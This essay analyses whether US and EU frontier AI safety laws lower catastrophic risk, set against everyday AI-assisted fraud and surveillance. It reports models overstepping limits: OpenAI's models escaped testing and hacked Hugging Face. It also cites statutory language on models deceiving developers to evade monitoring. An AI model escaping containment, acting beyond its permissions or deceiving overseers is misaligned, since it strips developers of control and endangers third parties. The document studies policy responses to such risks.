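# Whether AI safety regulation will reduce catastrophic risk, and why everyday misuse may matter more to firms

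## What is the disagreement about, and what do its terms mean?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. They can write, program, analyse data and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. In September 2025 California became the first US state with a law specifically for them, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York and Illinois have since followed, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put the California law into practice. These laws are aimed at rare disasters, but people already use commercially available models for fraud, hacking and surveillance. People disagree about whether the laws make a disaster less likely, and about whether the companies that build the models have more reason to worry about a disaster or about this everyday misuse.

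### A fraud ring and a pandemic

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a scam operation, very likely run from Cambodia, that used the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, to invent dating profiles and investment experts, translate messages to targets, and produce images of forged passports and legal notices. The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets, and in some they mentioned victims who lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not check those figures and does not know the total. It found the accounts using a lead from WhatsApp and banned them.

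Suppose instead that someone gets a model's help in making a virus more contagious and then releases it, killing thousands of people. There is no known attack of this kind.

Fraud with AI, by contrast, is routine. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 AI-related complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre in 2025, with reported losses of $893 million. The average loss of just under $40,000 per complaint is ruinous for many of the victims, but the total is spread over thousands of separate events. Because these events are so common, a company can count them, try a safeguard and see whether the count falls. It can't do this with the engineered virus, because there are no past cases to count and the first one might be the catastrophe.

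In the Cambodian case, the scammers were OpenAI's users, and the people they harmed were strangers to the company. Economists would call this third-party harm (harm to people who have no dealings with the product's maker), as opposed to customer harm. Misuse can be bad for business without hurting customers. A pandemic would hurt the company's customers, staff and shareholders, but nearly all of its victims would still be third parties.

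Whether anyone could trace the harm to a particular firm is less clear-cut than the contrast suggests. OpenAI could see the scammers' chats, but its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that offenders typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several models at different stages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its Claude models, describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps. Claude held the conversations, a second company's model suggested replies for hired workers, and another model made the pictures. It would be hard to say how much of a victim's loss to attribute to each developer. For an engineered virus, investigators might not even agree that there had been an attack. Anthropic makes this point about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that circulates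 naturally, so a deliberate release would be hard to tell from an ordinary outbreak.

Fraud losses begin within weeks of the misuse and continue, whereas nobody knows whether or when a catastrophe will happen.

### Near is not the same as small

How large a danger is doesn't determine how soon it arrives, so the pandemic may not be more distant than the fraud ring. In tests, Anthropic found that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. The company can no longer give that assurance for its current models. In one of its cases, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application, in about an hour, on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable an immune defence.

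Anthropic does not accuse the scientists in these cases of intending harm, or see the cases as a sign of an imminent biological threat. A researcher working on bird flu got mostly clerical help, because the company's filters had limited the work to its weakest models. The cases do not show that a model on sale today would bring about a mass-casualty attack, but they are reason enough not to treat that possibility as a problem only for later models.

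Harm can also affect a great many people without being a catastrophe in the usual sense. The dating apps reached at least 25,000 people in two weeks. A single Claude subscriber built a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards.

The Malian platform runs on language models installed on local machines, so it stayed in place when Anthropic banned the subscriber's account. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, raise the same difficulty from the start, because the developer cannot monitor how people use the downloaded copies or withdraw them.

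### Misuse and loss of control

Everything described so far is misuse, in which a person or group deliberately uses a model to harm others. Everyday misuse is misuse of models already on sale that causes less than catastrophic harm. Loss of control instead occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user in a way they cannot readily stop.

OpenAI also had an example of that in 2026, when its own models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). No scammer was behind the attack, and there was no account to ban. Companies can fight misuse by checking who their users are, refusing some requests and watching for suspicious patterns, but these measures do little when the problem starts with the model. For that, companies need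 secure test environments, monitoring of the model's own actions and a way to shut it down. Both causes can contribute to the same event, for instance if a criminal deliberately releases an agent and then cannot regain control of it.

Either cause could in principle lead to a catastrophe. Catastrophic risk generally means the chance of mass death, very large economic damage or loss of human control over AI. California's legislators wrote a much narrower definition because they needed one that a court could apply.

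### What counts as catastrophic under SB 53

In the enacted text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. "Work" here covers developing, storing, using and deploying the model, and a frontier model is one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. The harm must arise from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of the following:

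1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It engages in a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision.
3. With the same lack of supervision, it does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretense) if a human had done it.
4. It evades the control of its developer or user.

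(The statute has three lettered items, because the cyberattack and the other crimes share one.)

A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models). Nor does it count if it comes from lawful activity of the federal government, or from harm done by a model together with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share value is not property damage. Several of these exclusions were concessions to the bill's opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

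Short accounts of the law often misstate the definition. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* mentions deaths but omits serious injuries. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the harm threshold as one more thing a model might do, so a risk that a model would escape its developer's control and hurt nobody would count as catastrophic, which it does not under the statute. The Hugging Face hack was roughly this kind of case. State officials said it did not reach the law's threshold for a mandatory report, Pho reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan calls the point unclear, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), and she has introduced a bill to lower the threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one.

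The definition requires the harm to come from a "single incident." The AI-related losses in the FBI figures total less than $1 billion, and even a total ten times larger would not qualify, because it would come from separate incidents. A fraud could qualify if an agent ran it unsupervised and it took more than $1 billion in a single incident, because theft by false pretense is on the list.

It is unclear whether the statute covers hacking under human direction. If a gang used a model at every step of an attack on a hospital network, but chose the targets and supervised the work itself, and 60 patients died, most people would call it a catastrophe. It quite possibly would not be one by the statute's standards, because the attack involved none of the listed kinds of weapon, the model did not evade anyone's control, and humans were overseeing it. Such an arrangement is plausible, since in the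 operations that Anthropic investigated, AI often carried out or coordinated the attack while humans set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. A court would have to decide whether that amounts to "meaningful" oversight, because the statute does not define the phrase.

### Three claims, and what would test them

The title question runs together three claims:

1. Safety laws lower catastrophic risk.
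2. Present models already enable serious misuse.
3. Firms have stronger reasons to prevent everyday misuse than to prevent a catastrophe.

Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others. For example, if firms have only weak reasons of their own to prevent a catastrophe, that is an argument for a law, but not evidence that the existing laws work.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is a nearly useless test of whether the laws work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% without a law and 0.5% with it. Halving the risk would be a major success, but a year with no catastrophe has a probability of 99% without the law and 99.5% with it. Each such year therefore favours the hypothesis that the law works by a factor of only 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005. It would take nearly 600 of them in a row to favour it by twenty to one.

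The evidence therefore has to come from the steps in between. The laws would have some support if they led a developer to delay a release or add a safeguard, or if officials learned of a danger through a mandatory report and somebody then fixed it. A difference between developers that a law covers and similar ones that it does not would be stronger evidence. The existence of safety frameworks, the published plans in which developers explain how they find and limit severe risks, is weak evidence. SB 53 requires large developers to have one, but the legislators noted in the AGORA text that the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily. It would count against the laws if the new documents turned into boilerplate (a worry Brookings raises), if serious incidents kept falling outside the definitions, or if dangerous capabilities spread through models that the laws do not cover.

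Ziosi says lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 is partly an attempt to escape this dilemma by making companies produce evidence. This makes it harder to judge whether the law reduces risk, since it could succeed in getting evidence but lower the risk only later, through better laws that follow. For now there are mostly opinions about its effect. Lost Coast Outpost quotes Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, which supports Bauer-Kahan's stricter bill, as saying that SB 53 may have made Californians "somewhat safer, but certainly not safe".

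There are many cases of misuse, but it is hard to tell whether a model "enabled" them, because a criminal who used a chatbot might have managed just as well without it. The relevant measure is uplift, how much more harm a person can do with a model than with the other tools available. Anthropic tries to judge uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The FBI's figures do not measure uplift, because a victim who believed a cloned voice might also have believed an ordinary phone call. They do not yet show a trend either, because 2025 was the first year for which the bureau reported AI-related losses, as KTVU noted in *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

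Good evidence of uplift would be a controlled comparison between people with and without a model, or a record of the same group doing much more after it adopted one. Anthropic's cases partly meet this standard. It judges that lone operators have run hacking campaigns against many victims that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. Evidence against uplift would be attempts that failed despite a model's help, or that got nothing from it beyond what a search engine offers. Anthropic reports something like this too. A group in Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance code for a rocket, and its test firing appears to have failed. The company warns that its published cases "aren't typical misuse". They are the most notable ones it found, so they are good evidence that such misuse is possible but don't reliably show how common it is.

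The claim about firms' reasons should compare everyday misuse with catastrophes of any cause, because an attack with an engineered virus is both misuse and a catastrophe. Evidence for the claim would be firms spending money, assigning staff and changing products after complaints, lawsuits, lost customers or higher insurance premiums, while making little comparable effort against dangers that have not yet hurt anybody. Evidence against it would be firms giving up revenue to guard against a disaster that has never happened. Anthropic, for one, appears to have done this by releasing its Claude Fable 5 model with safeguards that restrict a wide range of biological research questions, which presumably turns away some paying scientists.

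It is hard to infer a company's motives from conduct like this, however. A company may act out of its managers' convictions, to protect its reputation, or because a law is in force or on the way. If the law is the reason, the spending shows what regulation can make a firm do, but very little about what the firm would have done on its own. The claim could also fail because firms' reasons to prevent everyday misuse may be fairly weak too. The Cambodian scammers' victims, for example, were not OpenAI's customers, so they could not respond by cancelling a subscription.

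## What do frontier AI safety laws require, and how could they lower the risk?

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, but mostly lets them decide what to commit to. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union's rules go somewhat further. How much any of these laws lowers the risk of a catastrophe depends on which models it covers, whether companies comply, and whether the measures they take would prevent a disaster.

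### The duties in SB 53

The law took effect in January 2026 and defines two tiers of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers.

A large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it approaches ten matters listed in AGORA's copy of the statute. These include how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models that it uses only internally. It must also explain how it protects the weights of unreleased models. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the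 model.) The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Developers of either size must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. A smaller developer's report mainly describes the product, including its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, as long as it describes what it removed and why. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

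Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk (this doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it)

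A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. They can report to the state Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger. If one of them sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

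Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. The suit can be over a missing document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident, or a company's failure to follow its own framework. The penalties apply only to large developers, so smaller ones have duties under the law but face no fine for ignoring them. For a large developer, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, although fines for several violations could add up.

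### New York dropped its ban on unsafe releases

New York's legislature first passed a much tougher bill. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction and for penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

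Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after agreeing changes with the legislature. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amending law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the original article with one modelled on SB 53 and drops the ban on releasing a dangerous model. It also lowers the penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

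The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the dropped ban under "strict liability", which normally means that a company is responsible for harm however careful it was. The label is misleading because a company would have broken the rule only by creating an unreasonable risk, which is closer to ordinary negligence.

What remains is still stricter than SB 53 in a few respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and can make rules and add reporting requirements without new legislation. A large developer can't operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement of its owners and contacts and paid its share of the office's costs. Unlike SB 53, the law has no whistleblower section.

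### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law is the first in the US to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

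Under the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor assesses the company's internal controls and whether it "has substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and transparency. Because this is a check on compliance, an auditor could honestly pass a company that follows a lax framework. Auditors may also be hard to find at first. Latham & Watkins expects financial auditors to lack the technical expertise and AI safety researchers to lack auditing experience.

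| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

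All three states use the same thresholds for computation and revenue, and the same definition of catastrophic risk.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than the American laws do. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models begin at 10^25 computing operations used in training, a tenth of the American threshold, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The European AI Office can also extend these duties to a smaller model if it poses a systemic risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

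The Act is vague about how to do this, so a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. Companies that sign the Code agree to use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The Code also covers harms that the American laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. A single death can be a reportable incident. Reporting deadlines range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to someone's health or property.

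The EU's duty to mitigate risks goes beyond SB 53, which requires a company to describe its approach to mitigation and then follow that description. Most leading American developers presumably want to sell in Europe, so they have to meet the EU's rules anyway. For them, the state laws may add less than they appear to.

### Requiring a plan and requiring safety

California's legislature had earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and its derivatives completely, and good documentation would not have excused a developer that couldn't. It would also have required operators of the computing clusters used for training to know who their customers were.

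Suppose a company finds in testing that its new model gives real help to someone trying to make a nerve agent. In its framework, the company said it would "consider additional safeguards" in such a case. It considers them, decides they would inconvenience too many chemists, and releases the model with a summary of the test results. The company has probably complied with SB 53. Under New York's original bill, the Attorney General could have asked a court to block the release because the risk was unreasonable. SB 1047's shutdown requirement would have mattered later, if the company had to withdraw the model after an attack.

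A standard of safety is hard to apply because nobody has caused a mass-casualty attack with a frontier model. A judge would have little evidence for deciding how large the risk was, let alone whether it was unreasonable. A developer would have the same difficulty before a release, and might hold back a useful model out of caution. Hochul's complaint about specificity has some merit here, but less when applied to a requirement like the shutdown capability, which an engineer can test.

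Newsom objected to SB 1047 for a different reason. In his veto message, quoted by CSIS, he wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. This is a fair point, and it applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later and which also covers only models above a size threshold. The more important difference between the bills was how much they required of companies. CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals have failed, while more modest ones that mirror what the industry already does have become law. The laws that passed are therefore easier to comply with, but also more limited in how much they can change what companies do.

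### From a legal duty to a smaller risk

A legal duty reduces catastrophic risk only if it changes what a company tests, discloses or secures, and if that change makes a disaster less likely or less deadly.

A company that has to describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities might, for example, run a test it had not planned and find that its model can guide a novice through making a virus more contagious. If the company then trains the model to refuse such requests and adds a filter for them, somebody who would have succeeded with the model's help might give up or make a mistake.

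The law could fail to lower the risk at any of these steps. The company might have run the test anyway, in which case the law changed nothing. It might have set its threshold so high that the result didn't count as dangerous. Users might get around the filter or switch to another model. Still, there seems to have been room for more testing. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which CSIS cites, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

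The security duty lowers risk more directly. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can train it further to remove its refusals. If the law leads a company to protect its weights better, it also preserves those other safeguards.

Incident reports mostly help after something has gone wrong. A warning within 24 hours could limit a disaster, for instance by letting health officials trace people exposed to a pathogen. A report after 15 days is more useful for preventing the next incident. But SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services order a company to fix a fault or withdraw a model. The office can pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, and one of them would have to act under other powers.

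Whistleblower protection helps indirectly, by making it harder for a company to skip its tests without anyone outside finding out.

### A rough formula

The argument so far fits in one line:

share of risk removed = share of risk covered × compliance × effectiveness of the measures

The first factor is the share of all catastrophic risk from AI that comes from models and activities the law covers. It is a share of risk rather than of models because one very capable model may carry more risk than a hundred weak ones. Compliance is the fraction of this covered risk for which developers follow the law. Effectiveness is how much of that risk their measures remove, beyond what they would have removed without the law.

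Nobody knows the real values, so the numbers here and in the table are invented. If the three factors were 0.7, 0.8 and 0.25, the law would remove 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.14, or 14% of the risk. A 1% annual chance of catastrophe would fall to 0.86%. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time.

| Case | Coverage | Compliance | Effectiveness | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 14% |
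| Half as much of the risk covered | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 7% |
| Every company complies | 0.7 | 1 | 0.25 | 17.5% |
| Measures work twice as well | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 28% |
| Measures add little to existing practice | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 2.8% |

Perfect compliance would add only 3.5 percentage points to the risk reduction in this example, because the measures themselves do little. More effective measures would add far more, but with coverage at 0.7, the law could remove at most 70% of the risk. If effectiveness is close to zero because the big developers were already doing everything in their frameworks, raising coverage or compliance would hardly reduce the risk.

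Compliance should be weighted by each company's share of the risk. Suppose a law covers two developers, a careful one that accounts for 10% of all the risk and a careless one that accounts for 60%, and only the careful one complies. If complying removes a quarter of a company's risk, the law reduces total risk by 2.5%. Counting companies instead would put compliance at half and give a reduction of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.25, or almost 9%. This kind of error seems likely in practice, since the companies most willing to follow a safety law are probably not the most dangerous ones.

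The formula also leaves out any harm the law does. If Newsom was right about the false sense of security, and officials or customers became less watchful because of the law, some of the gain would disappear.

### Which risks do the laws cover?

The computation threshold is practical because developers can estimate how much computation a model will use before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But computation is a crude measure of danger. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computation, so models as dangerous as today's largest will eventually fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations.

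CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above that threshold, made by OpenAI and xAI, and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concludes that the American laws would in practice cover only those two companies. They probably cover more, because Epoch's figures are outside estimates and the statutes also count the computation developers use for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Still, some large models clearly face the EU's strictest duties but none under the state laws.

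California can adjust its threshold only slowly. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them.

The revenue threshold creates another gap, because frontier developers below it don't need a safety framework. They still have to publish the basic transparency report and report incidents, so CSIS is not quite right to treat the threshold as a condition for being covered at all. But a start-up could raise billions from investors, train a model as capable as any on the market, and be exempt from the most important duty until the year after its sales passed $500 million. New York's original bill would have covered such a company, since it was based on developers' spending on computing. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*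 notes that the final version uses revenue instead.

#### Models that stay inside the company

Under SB 53, a model is deployed when a third party can use it, so a company that uses a model only for its own research does not have to publish a transparency report about it. The framework still has to address internal use, and the Office of Emergency Services receives the confidential summaries. But the public may learn very little about a company's most capable model before it is released. Unreleased models can still be dangerous, as OpenAI's were when they escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face.

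This gap could become more serious if AI fully automates AI research. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues list that possibility among the problems that California still has to address. Such automation would presumably start inside a company, with models that no customer has seen.

#### Open-weight and foreign models

The laws impose the same duties on developers that train models above the threshold, whether or not they release the weights. For an open-weight model, though, a safety framework is useful mainly before release, because afterward the developer can't withdraw downloaded copies and anyone can retrain them to stop refusing harmful requests.

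The best open-weight models now come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the leading closed models. A dangerous capability may therefore be available only from a few American companies at first, and then in a free download within a year or so. As a result, the laws' coverage of any one capability starts high and then falls. A filter on a closed model may still be very useful if it gives governments and hospitals those months to prepare, but it is much less useful as a permanent barrier.

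On paper, foreign developers are not exempt. New York's law applies to frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, which seems to include a Chinese model that a New York company runs on its own servers. But the state would probably struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no assets or staff in the US. Many of these models may also fall below the computation threshold.

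One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model can acquire much of the stronger one's ability with a fraction of the computation. The statutes count the computation used to train a model and later modify it, but they don't clearly count what was used to train a separate model whose outputs the developer used. New York's original bill covered distilled models if they cost more than $5 million in computing. The legislature removed this provision, and CSIS suggests this may be partly because a rule that names distillation would miss small, powerful models made by other techniques. That is an argument for a broader rule, but the final law doesn't address distillation or the other techniques.

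### Can a company write itself an easy plan?

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, but no official has to approve the framework first, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise little. A company that promises to delay any model that fails a specific test may be fined if it releases the model, while a promise to "take the results into account" carries much less legal risk.

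A company can also weaken its framework later. Suppose it has promised not to release a model above a capability threshold without a particular safeguard, and a competitor is about to overtake it. It can rewrite the promise, and under SB 53 it then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, which doesn't have to convince anyone. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each matter, which might make vague promises harder to defend, and the state's new office could add reporting requirements. Illinois auditors will be able to criticise weak internal controls, but they will measure compliance against a framework that the company wrote itself.

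The best reply to this objection is that the laws are a first step, meant to produce evidence for better ones. Singer and colleagues call the approach "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose their evidence, and government bodies check the companies' claims. The think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also supports starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Published frameworks let outsiders compare what companies test for. If a company drops a commitment, it has to do so publicly, and legislators can cite the change when proposing a stricter law.

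This reply depends on the evidence being informative. Companies can black out parts of the public versions, the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's yearly report on incidents will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. Legislators may learn little from a vague framework, and the weakness they most need to know about may be missing from the documents. SB 53 does forbid materially misleading statements about a company's catastrophic risks, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

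Singer and colleagues accept that the law is incomplete. California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The legislature would then have to act on this better evidence, and so far the industry has gotten many of the toughest provisions removed.

### Federal policy and the threat of preemption

The US still has no federal law like SB 53. President Trump's administration has mostly tried to stop the states from regulating AI, as CSIS recounts. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. In December 2025 the president issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override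 state laws.

The administration became more worried about safety after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities. Officials considered requiring a government review before powerful models could be released, but the executive order the president signed in June sets up a voluntary process for companies to give the government early access to their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, has early-access agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements may lead to better testing than the state laws do, since government experts examine the model itself, but a company can refuse to take part.

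The administration may have little power over state AI laws without Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress can override them by statute, and under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

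A draft federal bill from June 2026 would preempt state laws related to AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Those laws very likely include the three frontier laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the draft together, and that a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

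If Congress overrode the state laws and put nothing comparable in their place, coverage in the formula would drop to zero. But preemption wouldn't necessarily increase the risk, because a strong federal law could do more than the states can. It would apply nationwide and could draw on the government's classified knowledge of weapons.

*The FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill that Trahan has published on her website, defines critical safety incidents more broadly than SB 53. It includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary by a non-lawyer, interprets this to include any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face hack. The commentary objects that the government would see many more incidents but could still act only on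 the large ones.

The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections has made a federal law more likely. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) writes that the new Congress could set a national standard and toughen oversight, but expects the patchwork of state laws to remain.

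## What evidence is there so far that such laws work?

Nobody has shown that a frontier AI law prevented a catastrophe, and too little time has passed since California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 for anyone to have done so. Older industries provide better evidence, because researchers have measured how inspections and compulsory planning affected common harms. Both seem to have helped, although this is weak evidence that they would prevent rare disasters. The first year of California's law is less encouraging. It produced some new documents and two disputed complaints, but the most serious known incidents came to light through other means.

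### What can anyone measure before a disaster?

A few years without a catastrophe provide almost no evidence about whether a law halved the risk, and they don't put a tight limit on the risk either. One year without a catastrophe would have less than a 5% chance only if the yearly risk were above 95%. For ten such years the threshold is 26%, and for thirty it is about 10%. (For n years, the formula is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).) Even these figures assume that the risk stays the same from year to year, which is hard to believe of AI.

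Frequent events that can lead to a catastrophe are easier to learn from than catastrophes themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents escape their developers' control 100 times a year, and that each escape has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in catastrophe. The yearly risk of catastrophe is then about 1%, and a law that halves the number of escapes would cut it to 0.5%. Noticing that change would take centuries of counting catastrophes but no more than a year of counting escapes, because luck alone rarely moves a count of 100 by more than about 20.

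The 1 in 10,000 figure is the weak point because each escape may be more dangerous if models become more capable in the meantime. The risk could then rise even as the count of escapes fell. The count also depends on how hard people look, so a law that makes companies search for escapes will probably increase the number of reports at first, even if it is working.

Compliance is easier to check, but a company can comply fully with a law that requires little. A delayed release is much better evidence that the law works, if the law caused the delay.

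### Inspections and written plans in other industries

One of the best studies of safety inspections is *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, which David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson published in *Science* in 2012. It used inspections by Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, which had picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. Inspectors normally go where there has just been an accident or a complaint. Those workplaces tend to have fewer accidents the next year even without an inspection, because the year that attracted the inspectors was unusually bad. Random selection keeps this drop from being mistaken for an effect of the inspection.

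The study compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Over the following four years, the inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries, and their injuries cost 26% less. They did not detectably lose jobs or sales, and they were no more likely to close.

This is strong evidence that inspections by officials who can impose fines reduce ordinary accidents, but it is almost no evidence about disasters. If a disaster strikes one workplace in 10,000 each year, we would expect about 0.16 disasters among 409 workplaces over four years, so the study could not have detected an effect even if inspections prevented every disaster.

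A fall in common accidents also doesn't necessarily mean that disasters are becoming rarer. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel chaired by James Baker later found that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for a sign that it had the danger of fires and explosions under control. An AI company could similarly mistake a fall in fraud complaints for evidence that its models were unlikely to escape.

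SB 53 does not provide for inspections. The advocacy group ARI warned about this in November 2025 in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, and correctly predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The closest thing to Levine's inspectors in any of the state laws is Illinois's yearly audit, which does not start until 2028.

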